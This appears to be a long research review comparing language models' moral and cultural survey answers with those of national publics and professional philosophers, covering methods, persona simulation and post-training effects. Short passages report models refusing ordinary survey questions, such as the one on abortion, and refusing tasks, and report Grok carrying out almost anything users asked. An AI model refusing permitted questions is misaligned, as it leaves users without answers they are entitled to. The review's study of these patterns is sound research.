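| Drug addicts as neighbours (1 object, 2 don't object) | 2 | 1.01 | 1.64 |

These figures make Claude look more extreme than it is. A national average combines the answers of people who disagree, so it almost never reaches the end of the scale. On the question about drug addicts, an average of 1.64 means that 64 percent of people in the most tolerant country gave the same answer as Claude. When a question has two options, a model that always gives the same answer will fall outside the range of national averages unless everyone in some country gives that answer too. Claude chose the most tolerant answer to all eight questions about unwelcome neighbours.

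The Economist's finding that models are often more extreme than the average respondent in every country has the same weakness. Reporting how many people in each country gave the model's answer would be more informative. On the self-expression axis, which combines several questions, Claude scored 1.88, just above Denmark, the highest-scoring country in Pourdavood's data, at 1.87.

Pourdavood also deliberately picked questions on which countries disagree most. This makes it easier to see which countries Claude resembles, but it means the figure of 31 out of 47 doesn't describe Claude's moral views in general. On questions where most of the world agrees, such as the importance of family, Claude may well agree with the majority.

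Most of this evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced. *Which Humans?* and the study by Tao and colleagues tested only older GPT models. Russo and colleagues included small models, such as GPT-4o-mini. The newest models in Kirgis's study, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from early 2025, and Pourdavood's main model dates from May of that year. The Economist and the Washington Post ran their tests in mid-2026 and included newer models, although The Economist also tested GPT-4o. The two models furthest along The Economist's self-expression axis came from their makers' lighter, cheaper lines. But the newer models lean in much the same direction as the older ones, so the lean is unlikely to be a quirk of early systems.

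### Effects of the training text

Talkie, the only model in The Economist's test outside the self-expression half of the map, offers vivid evidence that training text shapes a model's values. Its makers introduced it in April 2026 as a "vintage" language model, one trained only on historical text (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

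Talkie answered that God is extremely important and that it was "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". It also favoured law and order more than any of the frontier models. Il Post reports that Talkie was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa.

Talkie differs from modern models in more than the age of its text, so comparing it with them is not a controlled experiment. It has 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Its post-training also differs. According to *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026), its makers fine-tuned the chat version on questions and answers extracted from reference works of the same period. That fine-tuning might make a model sound traditional whatever text it was trained on before. To isolate the effect of the text's age, researchers would have to train two models of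 the same size with the same post-training, one on old text and the other on modern text.

Talkie's answers also can't stand in for a poll of people in 1930. Its text dates from 1831 to 1930, though *Chronologic* (2026) notes that more of it probably comes from the later years. In that study's tests, the chat version seemed to have trouble even with fill-in-the-blank questions, so it may have misunderstood some of the survey questions. The people who wrote books and newspapers in that period were also not typical of the public.

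Despite these problems, training a model on old text is a better way to study the influence of text than telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* warns that such prompts don't reliably remove what the model has learned about later events.

Stronger evidence about causes comes from research on politics. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies of how governments affect models' answers. In one, they found that models were more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less media freedom. They rightly call this result correlational, because countries with little media freedom differ from others in many ways that could affect what people write.

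They therefore also searched open collections of training text for state-coordinated media and ran pretraining experiments, in which researchers choose the text a model learns from and can therefore attribute changes in its answers to that text. The team concludes that government control of the media already influences models through their training data. This causal evidence concerns attitudes to governments. Text about abortion or eating meat probably affects a model's answers in the same way, but the study doesn't test that.

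### Prompt language and the developer's country

A model that absorbs the opinions in its training text might answer as Chinese people do when someone asks in Chinese, or when a Chinese company built it. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas on ten Chinese and ten American models. Each model received 36 questions about moral foundations and 19 from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. The models answered 20 times each in Chinese and English, with a Chinese persona, an American persona or none.

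The researchers compared the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. They first standardised each person's and each model's ratings, so their measure is equivalent to correlation and can't show whether a model is more permissive than people overall.

All 20 models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese people, even though the main analysis compared Chinese people with the models' answers in Chinese. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only about a tenth smaller for Chinese-made models than for American ones. On the moral foundations questions, the main analysis found no evidence that the developer's country made a difference.

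Some of the gap comes from particular issues. Like Americans, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese people did, and physical punishment as less justifiable. On the moral foundations questions, the models and the Americans both gave high ratings to statements about care, while Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. These comparisons cover only two countries, however, and Pourdavood's ranking shows that a model can be closer to Americans than to Chinese people and closer still to Germans.

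The analysis of the World Values Survey questions also leaves out five models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o, because they always refused to answer some questions, such as the one on abortion. More of them answered when the researchers gave them a nationality, and the pattern was the same.

Asking the questions in people's own language made the models' answers slightly more similar to theirs, by about 0.04 on the World Values Survey questions. Asking the models to answer as someone of that nationality had an effect of about the same size. This evidence is causal, because the researchers changed the language or the persona and kept the model and the questions the same. It doesn't show why the language matters. A model might have learned different opinions from Chinese text, for example, or it might understand Chinese less well.

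The language of the prompt can matter more for political questions than for moral ones. Waight and colleagues found that prompts in Chinese produced more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders than the same questions in English. Censorship may explain this difference, since the Chinese government has more reason to control writing about its leaders than writing about moral questions such as divorce.

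The evidence on the developer's country is only correlational, because nobody can assign models to countries at random, and Chinese and American companies also differ in their data, budgets and methods. Haslett and colleagues suggest several reasons why Chinese and American models might still be alike: about half of the text on the internet is in English, most companies use similar post-training to make models harmless, and some Chinese models may have learned from the output of American ones. These are reasonable guesses, but companies reveal too little about their training for outsiders to check them.

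The developer's country is a poor guide to individual models too. Tunguz points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place on The Economist's map, while R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. He attributes the difference between the two DeepSeek models to post-training, but offers no evidence. Kirgis found that models from the same developer tended to cluster, especially OpenAI's. Each company's post-training could explain this, but so could the training text that a company's models often share.

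### A written constitution

Anthropic writes down the values it wants Claude to have, so its method of post-training might seem to offer a clearer test. In this method, called Constitutional AI, a model evaluates and revises answers according to a list of principles, the constitution. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes Anthropic's 2023 constitution as a set of short rules that drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. One rule was to choose the response that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood".

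Pourdavood argues that such rules push a model to extremes. If training repeatedly rewards the least discriminatory answer, the model will end up at the tolerant end of every scale, even if the people who inspired the rule hold more moderate views. This would explain why Claude so often chose the last point on the scale. Training on people's preferences, by contrast, should draw a model towards their average view.

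The explanation is plausible, but Pourdavood's results don't establish it. He tested only Claude models, so he had no comparison with a model that lacked a constitution. A simpler possible explanation for Claude choosing the ends of scales is that the prompt told it to select the option that best represented its view, and a model may lack the ambivalence that leads many people to pick a middle option. Pourdavood acknowledges this, and says he can't separate the constitution's influence from that of the training text and other post-training.

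Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash, neither of which comes from Anthropic, went further along The Economist's self-expression axis than any country, which is further evidence against a large role for the constitution. Two of the 2023 principles, reproduced in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), were instructions to avoid offending non-Western traditions and people from less industrialised, rich or capitalistic cultures, so the principles don't all point towards Western liberalism. If the constitution strongly affected everything it mentioned, we might expect Claude to defer more to such cultures than it does.

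Pourdavood tested this with requests for advice. In one, a father from a traditional family wrote that his 19-year-old son had just come out as gay, and asked what he should do. Pourdavood sent each of 55 such requests first without a location, and then with an opening sentence that placed the writer in one of 12 countries, from Sweden to Egypt. A second copy of Claude rated the position each reply implied. On a sample of 40 replies, its ratings were close to those of a human coder.

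For the 11 countries with survey data, the location left the implied position unchanged in 75 percent of cases. When the position did change, it moved towards the country's average 60 percent of the time. This evidence is also causal, because only the opening sentence differed, but it shows the effect of a very slight hint. A fuller description of the writer's beliefs might have had more influence. It is also unclear whether Claude should have changed its advice more, since a father writing from Egypt may not share most Egyptians' views.

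Removing the survey instructions raised Claude's refusal rate from 15 to 44 percent but barely changed the answers it gave. On the 33 questions that it answered both with and without them, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.98. This suggests that Claude's positions come from its training and not from the instructions in the prompt, but it can't show which part of the training produced them.

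Comparing two copies of the same model trained on different constitutions would be a better test. Anthropic and its partners have done something similar. According to Pourdavood, Saffron Huang and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 Americans help write a constitution, and a model trained on it showed less bias than one trained on the company's own version. This suggests that the choice of principles affects a model's answers. However, the experiment measured bias, not agreement with the public on moral questions, and all the participants were American.

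The results for Claude may also not apply to later versions. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in 2025, before Anthropic published its current constitution, which *Living constitutions* describes as favouring broad values and good judgment over rigid rules. If rules like "choose the least discriminatory response" did push the older model to the ends of the scales, models trained on the new constitution should give more moderate answers to the same 55 questions.

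## How models compare with professional philosophers

In the few tests so far, recent language models mostly choose the answer that philosophers favour when philosophers have a clear favourite. The models still tend to agree with one another on questions that divide philosophers. This evidence is weaker than the evidence comparing models with the public, because most people who gave models the PhilPapers survey did so informally, and some asked each question only once.

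Testers also give models different tasks. Some ask a model for its own answers to the survey, while others tell it to answer as a particular philosopher would. The second task measures how well the model imitates philosophers, not what stance it states when a user asks for one.

### Freeborn's test

David Freeborn asked a variety of models for their own answers to the 2020 survey. According to Northeastern University, he concluded that the models "tend to compress the disagreement space". For example, if philosophers were split evenly between two views, two picked at random would disagree half the time, while two models that always chose the same view would never disagree.

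The models also differed from philosophers on some questions. Besides favouring vegetarianism or veganism, they put reasons before value when asked which normative concept is most fundamental. If value comes first, we have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whereas if reasons come first, calling pain bad just means that we have reasons to avoid or relieve it. People on both sides of this theoretical dispute can agree about what to do.

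Freeborn noticed that the models' answers fit two clusters of belief, which he calls "Bayesian rationalist" and "effective altruist". Bayesian rationalists think people should hold beliefs with degrees of confidence and revise them by the rules of probability. Effective altruists try to work out, often with numbers, how to do the most good. *The AIs seem like EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a similar impression from just two prompts. One reader wondered whether the phrase "morally speaking" in the prompts had affected the answers, since few users talk that way. The reply was that recent models seem to answer much the same when the prompts are reworded neutrally, but this was also only an impression.

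A separate study supports Freeborn's observation that Claude and Grok are more alike than their marketing suggests. Manny Rayner, a researcher at the University of South Australia, compared Grok-4 with other leading models on controversial topics and found that their views were similar, according to PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding*.

Northeastern's account of Freeborn's test doesn't give percentages, the prompts, the number of runs or a full list of models. It is good evidence of a pattern, but without these details readers can't tell how strong the pattern is or how much of it depends on the prompt.

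### Two smaller tests

*What does AI believe in?* describes a December 2022 test that put the 30 questions of the 2009 survey to four OpenAI models, asking which stance on each topic was "more persuasive". If a model declined to choose, the tester asked which stance was "more rationally justified". The most capable model, text-davinci-003, matched philosophers on 53 percent of the questions, or on 90 percent if questions on which the model or the philosophers had no definite answer also count as matches.

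Both figures overstate the agreement. The paper lists only ten specific views that the model shared with philosophers, a third of the total. The 53 percent presumably also includes questions where philosophers mostly answered "other" and the model wouldn't choose. The 90 percent includes everything except three clear disagreements, so refusals to answer count as agreement. The model took no position on the trolley case, moral realism or normative ethics.

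The models also misunderstood one question because of its wording. It concerns philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like us but have no conscious experience. The models took it to be about ordinary zombies until the tester added the word "philosophical".

The January 2025 test, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, got much more definite answers. It used the same prompt for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how four of the five models answered the main moral questions.

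| Question | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 | Grok-2 | Most philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | switch | switch | switch | switch | switch |
| Footbridge | push | don't push | don't push | don't push | don't push |
| Meta-ethics | realism | realism | realism | realism | realism |
| Normative ethics | virtue ethics | virtue ethics | consequentialism and deontology | consequentialism | no majority |

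DeepSeek-R1 also answered in favour of moral realism and switching the trolley, but its answer on normative ethics favoured deontology. All five models gave the same answers to two questions on which philosophers have a clear majority view, but their answers differed on normative ethics, where philosophers have no clear majority.

On other topics, the models agreed with one another more than philosophers do. On nine of the 30 questions in 2009, philosophers chose "other" more often than any listed view. The four models in the table all favoured the same listed view on five of those nine. For example, all four favoured egalitarianism in political philosophy and the view that moral judgments motivate people by themselves. This fits Freeborn's finding, although the models split on the other four questions.

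The models' verdicts are also only loosely connected to the moral theories they chose. GPT-4o chose virtue ethics, then justified pushing the man by the need to minimise harm, which is a consequentialist reason. DeepSeek favoured deontology but gave a similar reason for switching the trolley. Many deontologist philosophers also think switching is permissible, but they would usually give a different reason.

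### What a single run can show

The January 2025 post gives one set of answers per model, and a single answer tells us very little about how often a model would give each response. If a model would answer "push" 40 percent of the time, it would appear to favour pushing in four in ten such tests. Two copies of that model would give different answers in 48 percent of single-run comparisons (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and a reader might mistake this for a difference in values.

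GPT-4o's choice to push the man in the footbridge case may have been due to chance. In early 2026, another informal test ran the survey five times on each of several models, including GPT-4o, at their default temperature. No model chose to push the man in any run. The two tests used different prompts, and OpenAI may have updated the model between them, so the different results could have other explanations. Still, one answer is not enough evidence to describe GPT-4o as a model that would push the man.

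Five runs are much better than one, but still few. If a model gives the same answer five times, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it would give that answer at least about 55 percent of the time, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Agreement across models adds evidence. In the 2026 test, every model switched the trolley in every run, which would be very unlikely if the models were close to undecided. So the models agree with most philosophers on this case, but show none of the dissent found among philosophers.

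### Can models imitate individual philosophers?

Companies and researchers might want to consult simulated philosophers instead of real ones, who are slow and often busy. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) tested whether simulated philosophers disagree with one another as much as real ones do.

Researchers collected the profiles of 277 philosophers who had made their views public on the PhilPeople website. For each philosopher, the models received a prompt that began "You are a professional philosopher at" and named the person's university. The prompt also gave the person's doctorate, up to five specialisms and up to eight areas of interest. The models then had to answer the survey's questions based on that profile, choosing from the listed options.

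These results come from persona prompting, so they don't show the models' own stances. A model could imitate philosophers badly and yet, when prompted without a persona, give the same answers as most of them.

Shi and Haupt scored each answer as 0 for "reject", 0.25 for "lean against", 0.5 for "agnostic", 0.75 for "lean toward" and 1 for "accept". For each question they calculated the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean answer. The variance is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 0.25 if half accept a view and half reject it. The table shows the average variance across questions. The last column gives the strongest correlation between any feature of the profiles, such as a specialism, and any philosophical view.

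| Source | Variance per question | Strongest link between profile and view |
|---|---|---|
| The 277 philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.028 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 |

People's answers had between 1.4 and 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers. On ten questions, Claude assigned every philosopher the same answer. The newest OpenAI model's answers had the least variance, so a more capable model is not necessarily better at matching how much people's answers vary.

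The loss of variation is milder in simulations of philosophers than in simulations of the general public. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulated respondents to the World Values Survey kept only about 24 percent of the standard deviation in people's answers, and that their answers to seven questions about ethical norms had no spread. Shi and Haupt's models kept roughly 65 to 83 percent of the standard deviation in philosophers' answers, calculated by taking the square root of the share of variance they kept. The two studies used different models and questions, but the philosophers' detailed profiles may have helped preserve the variation.

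Part of the missing variance comes from the design of the test. Variation among philosophers has two sources:

total variance = variance between profiles + average variance within a profile

Two philosophers with the same training and specialism often disagree. Shi and Haupt's method leaves out almost all of this variation because they set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give practically the same answer whenever it gets the same profile. Any method that makes one best guess per profile will usually produce too little variance, since it ignores differences between people who share a profile. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that conventional statistical models also gave too narrow a range when they predicted people's survey answers, and that language models' answers were more realistically varied but less accurate. Shi and Haupt say they have not yet tested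 how temperature affects their results.

The philosophers had answered only 19 percent of the possible questions, whereas the models' simulated answers covered 36 to 70 percent. If philosophers mostly post their views on questions they feel strongly about, the real variance across the profession may be lower than 0.062.

### Invented links between specialism and view

The stronger finding is that models rely too much on a philosopher's specialism. One survey question is what makes someone the same person over time. On the biological view, a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. GPT-5.1 attributed this view to almost all the philosophers of biology and almost nobody else, with a correlation of 0.93 between specialism and view. Four of the seven models showed a similar link, and in their answers philosophers of biology were on average 43 percentage points more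 likely than others to hold the biological view.

Real philosophers of biology show no such pattern. In the sample of 277, the difference was 11 points and not statistically significant. That proves little, because the sample had fewer than five of these specialists, but the full PhilPapers survey of 1,785 respondents also found no significant link. The models seem to have connected two phrases because they contain the same word.

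Other links are real, but the models exaggerate them. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, while in the models' answers the difference was 69 points. Specialists in the philosophy of religion are 61 points more likely than others to believe in God. Shi and Haupt say that GPT-5.1 reproduced this link accurately, with a correlation of 0.88, but 0.88 is far stronger than any correlation they found among real philosophers.

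Together with the variance figures, this suggests that simulated philosophers vary too little overall and too much by specialism. The models leave out most of the disagreement within each field and replace some of it with stereotypes. A company that consulted simulated ethicists and simulated philosophers of religion would find more agreement within each group than there is among the real philosophers.

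Shi and Haupt also examined which views go together. For example, philosophers who think the mind is physical tend to be atheists. The correlations between questions in the models' answers barely resembled those in the philosophers' answers, with a match of at most 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the philosophers' correlations are themselves very uncertain, because only 19 percent of their answers were filled in. If the 277 philosophers chose their questions independently, only about ten would have answered both questions in a typical pair (277 × 0.19 × 0.19). Correlations from ten people are so erratic that even an excellent imitation would match them poorly.

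### The effect of fine-tuning

Shi and Haupt then tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B by training it further on philosophers' answers from 2009. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. The preferred answer was the one a philosopher had given, and the other was its opposite. They had 3,434 pairs from 226 philosophers.

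The training made the overall strength of the links between questions more realistic, reducing the error on Shi and Haupt's main measure by 60 percent. But the variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and the model now assigned all the philosophers the same answer on 15 questions. The diversity of its answers on whether abortion is permissible, measured by entropy, fell by 41 percent.

At the same time, the model's typical error in applied ethics dropped from 0.54 to 0.25. This drop overstates the improvement, because the fine-tuned model also chose "agnostic" much more often. An agnostic answer is never more than half the scale away from anyone's view, so a model can reduce its error by giving that answer more often. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement and miss the loss of disagreement.

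Shi and Haupt suggest several possible causes, including too little training data and a method that rewards one correct answer instead of a spread of answers. They tried only one small model and one method, so their result doesn't show that fine-tuning always has this drawback.

### A parallel case from the philosophy of science

A model can reproduce philosophers' average view well and still miss their disagreement. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to impersonate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had rated their agreement with 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100 percent. The survey concerned scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it really is.

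The average ratings were close. The typical gap between people and their simulated counterparts was 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The model can't have memorised the survey's results, because OpenAI released it before they came out. The physicists' result is more impressive, because their prompts gave only their field, experience and type of research. The philosophers' prompts also stated their position in the debate over realism, which revealed much of the answer.

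The model was much worse at reproducing the spread of people's ratings. The standard deviation of people's ratings was about 15 points larger than the model's for physicists and 12 points larger for philosophers. The model's ratings formed a bell shape around the average, while people's were often spread evenly along the scale or bunched at one end. The simulated participants were also slightly less inclined towards realism than people, and more consistent in their answers.

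Pizzochero and Dellaferrera are more optimistic than Shi and Haupt, but their results don't conflict, since both teams found too little variation. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera emphasise how well the model did on averages, which is the right test for someone who only wants to know where a profession leans. Answers to questions about electrons may also be easier to simulate than answers to questions about abortion or punishment, where personal convictions matter more.

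### Moral questions and the rest

The survey has so few questions on practical morality that a model's agreement with philosophers on metaphysics or epistemology could hide disagreement on ethics. Whether this happens seems to depend on the test.

The table shows how often the models' own answers matched the leading view among philosophers. It covers the 21 questions from 2009 on which one of the listed views led. Three of them concern morality: the trolley case, moral realism, and whether moral judgments express beliefs. Mixed answers and refusals count as failures to match.

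| Test | Moral questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, December 2022 | 1 of 3 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2, January 2025 | 12 of 12 | 60 of 72 |

In the 2022 test, nine of the ten matches were on subjects other than morality, so the overall figure was almost no evidence about ethics. In the 2025 test, the models agreed with philosophers more on morality than on other subjects. They differed mainly on topics such as whether beauty is objective and whether laws of nature are more than regular patterns. Similarly, the largest reported gaps in the 2026 test were on race and metaphysics. For example, 83 percent of the models' answers favoured revising racial categories, compared with 32 percent of philosophers. So agreement on metaphysics does not seem to have inflated the more recent results.

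This is weak reassurance, because it rests on only three moral questions, and only the trolley case is about what to do. That case is also among the most discussed examples in philosophy, so a model could have learned the standard answer without any general tendency to side with philosophers. The January 2025 test used the survey's core questions, which don't cover abortion or capital punishment. Northeastern reports two disagreements from Freeborn's longer test, on reasons and on eating animals. Both are within ethics, but two examples don't show how common such disagreements were.

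The imitation study suggests that applied ethics is harder for models than most other areas of philosophy. On Shi and Haupt's measure of typical error, where lower is better, the models scored 0.217 in epistemology, 0.229 in metaphysics, 0.234 in general ethics and 0.265 in applied ethics. The question on capital punishment had an error of 0.402, among the five highest. The paper's separate results for each model average about 0.37 for applied ethics and 0.25 for metaphysics, a much larger gap, and the paper doesn't explain why the two sets of figures differ.

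These errors partly reflect how much philosophers disagree, since it is easy to predict an answer that everyone gives. Almost all philosophers accept that other people have minds, and the models' error on that question was only 0.114. But the variance of philosophers' answers was 0.002, so a program that always predicted the average answer would have had an error of about 0.045. On arguments for the existence of God, the same program would have had an error of about 0.41, also lower than the models' 0.45. On these figures, knowing a philosopher's background did not help the models on either question. A fair comparison between ethics and metaphysics would measure the models against such a program in each field, which Shi and Haupt don't do.

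### Why models agree with one another

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which probably explains a good deal about which answers they favour. Newcomb's problem is a possible example. A very reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone, leaving behind a second box that contains a small sum. Four of the five models in the January 2025 test took only the closed box, and in the 2026 test the strongest models always did. This choice is popular among the rationalist writers Freeborn mentions, who have discussed the problem at length online. If these writers are overrepresented in the training text, models from any company would pick up their answer.

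But shared training text doesn't by itself explain why models agree so much, because the text also contains the philosophers' disagreements. A model that simply reproduced it would vary its answers roughly in proportion to how often each view appears. Something else must make a model give the most common view nearly every time.

Post-training is the most likely cause of the models' narrow range of answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the lack of variety in repeated answers to instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, and reports that further training on ordinary text doesn't have the same effect. Training on preferred answers also reduced variety in Shi and Haupt's fine-tuned Llama, although they trained it on philosophers' views and not on what makes a good assistant.

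If most companies reward similar qualities, such as concern for harm and respect for individuals, post-training could also push their models towards the same side, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* altered three models to weaken their safety training. One became clearly less accurate at predicting survey answers, another became slightly less accurate, and the third hardly changed. Similar training methods may therefore affect models differently.

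Requiring models to pick a listed option can make their agreement look stronger than it is. Suppose five models each give one view a probability of 60 percent and its rival 40 percent. At a temperature of 0, all five will choose the leading view every time. If each model instead answers once at random according to those probabilities, all five will agree only about 9 percent of the time. Forced choice also rules out the answer "other", which nearly a quarter of philosophers gave on the trolley case.

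However, format can't fully explain this. The 2026 test used default temperatures, but its models still never varied on the trolley or footbridge cases. The January 2025 prompt allowed mixed answers, such as Gemini's combination of consequentialism and deontology, but the models still agreed on most questions.

Models differ more when they have to act than when they answer surveys. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, which gives models 100 realistic dilemmas, such as a doctor's request to bypass the rules and enrol a child in a cancer study. Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok carried out almost anything users asked for. This doesn't contradict the survey results, which measure stated views rather than conduct, but it means that two models can choose the same options in a questionnaire and treat the same user very differently.

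An experiment could separate the three explanations for the models' agreement. Researchers would ask several models the same questions before and after post-training, in both forced-choice and free-text formats, and repeat each question many times. If the models already agreed before post-training, their shared training text would be the main cause. If they agreed only afterwards, the main cause would be post-training, and if the agreement disappeared in free text, the main cause would be the forced-choice format.

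## Do models side with common practice, philosophers or reformers?

A model can agree with the public's or philosophers' opinions on a question without agreeing with what either group does. Eating animals, helping distant strangers, and harming one person to save several are useful issues for checking this because people's habits, survey answers, academic opinion and calls for reform don't all match on them.

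### Eating animals

Most people eat meat, but we can't infer from this that they think it is permissible. Some have never considered the question, and others feel guilty and carry on. The polls on animals don't settle what people think either. The 2017 US survey result on farmed animals' pain is about what animals feel, not whether we may eat them. Someone could oppose factory farming and still accept eating a chicken that lived outdoors. Gallup asks about fur and medical testing on animals, but not about food.

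In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, philosophers answered a direct question about whether it is morally permissible to eat animals or animal products in ordinary circumstances.

| Answer | Eating animals | Eating animal products | Philosophers (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnivorism | permissible | permissible | 48.0 |
| Vegetarianism | impermissible | permissible | 26.5 |
| Veganism | impermissible | impermissible | 18.4 |
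| Other | – | – | 9.9 |

Omnivorism is the most common answer among philosophers but falls short of a majority. Up to 45 percent think eating meat is wrong, though the exact share is unclear because some endorsed more than one answer. If two in every hundred philosophers switched from omnivorism to vegetarianism, the critics of meat would be ahead. Philosophers were asked whether eating meat is permissible, not whether they eat it, so we don't know how many of the critics do.

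The models were divided too. In the January 2025 test, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, GPT-4o chose veganism, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose vegetarianism, and Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 chose omnivorism. Two of the four therefore went further than the philosophers' most common answer. Four philosophers could easily have done the same, because if 45 percent of philosophers reject eating meat, at least two of four picked at random would reject it about 61 percent of the time. The test is also limited because each model answered only once.

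The reasons the models gave are milder than the labels suggest. GPT-4o answered that it is better not to take part in practices that harm animals when there are alternatives, but an act can be better without being required. Claude objected to industrial farming, but that objection does not rule out eating meat from other sources. Gemini and Grok appealed to human biology, which shows that people are able to eat meat, not that doing so is morally permissible. Gemini added that people should minimize animals' suffering, so its practical advice might not differ much from Claude's.

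David Freeborn's test found a clearer lean. According to Northeastern University, most of his models favoured vegetarianism or veganism over omnivorism, the most common answer among philosophers. How far the models differ from philosophers depends on how many chose vegetarianism and how many chose veganism. A model that always answers "vegetarianism" gives the same answer as about a quarter of philosophers, and over 40 percent share the view that eating meat is wrong. One that always answers "veganism" gives the same answer as fewer than one in five.

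Freeborn wonders whether the models are showing solidarity with other non-human agents. A more mundane explanation is that the training text contains disproportionately many arguments against eating meat.

### Helping distant strangers

Few people give a kidney to a stranger, and most spend far more on themselves and their families than on people abroad. Effective altruists think people should give more, however far away the recipients are.

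Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, tested how far models agree with demands of this kind. They used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists and philosophers published in 2018. Utilitarians hold that we should aim only to maximise the well-being of everyone, counting each person equally, and that no other moral rule limits this aim. The questionnaire splits this into two attitudes and measures each on its own scale:

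- *Impartial beneficence* is concern for everyone's good, even at a cost to oneself. Its five statements include that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one, and that people should not favour those who are close to them.
- *Instrumental harm* is willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. Its four statements include that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it is necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

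People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It makes sense to measure willingness to harm others separately from willingness to make personal sacrifices, because a devoted aid worker may refuse to hurt anyone, while a callous person may be willing to sacrifice a stranger but not to give up anything personally.

Marraffini and colleagues put each statement to 15 models in six versions, which varied the order of the options and whether 1 or 7 meant strong agreement. They ran each version ten times, for 540 answers per model. Reversing the numbers reveals which models ignore the meaning of the scale. A model that always answered 6 would average 4 over the numbered versions and look neutral, but its answers would alternate between 6 and 2 once converted to a single scale. The team discarded 5 of the 30 averages because the answers behind them varied too much.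 They chose the cut-off by looking at a chart, so another team might have discarded more or fewer.

The table gives the averages, with a dash for those that the team discarded.

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | **3.65** | **3.31** |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Falcon 7B | 5.84 | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.49 | – |
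| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| Yi 34B | 4.63 | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.21 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Falcon 40B | – | – |

The researchers conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence. Ten of the 14 usable averages are significantly above the public's, and the mean of all 14 is 4.73, more than a point above the public's. But the highest-scoring models are mostly small. Of the four most capable models tested, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B did not differ significantly from the public, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored significantly lower.

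Marraffini and colleagues report that larger models' views are closer to the public's. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much more capable. These results therefore don't establish that strong support for impartial beneficence is a lasting trait of language models.

The significance tests also overstate how certain the results are, because they treat a model's 300 answers on impartial beneficence as independent evidence when the answers concern just five statements. To check whether the choice of statements mattered, the team had GPT-4 draft 110 new ones. Three experts in utilitarianism rated them, and 90 remained after corrections. Nine openly available models then responded to these.

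The new averages differed from the old ones by at most 0.8 points. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the team could rule out a difference of more than one point. This is somewhat reassuring, but one point is a wide margin because the typical gap between the models and the public is about that size. The extended test also left out GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. No people answered the new statements, so the test can't show how far the models are from the public.

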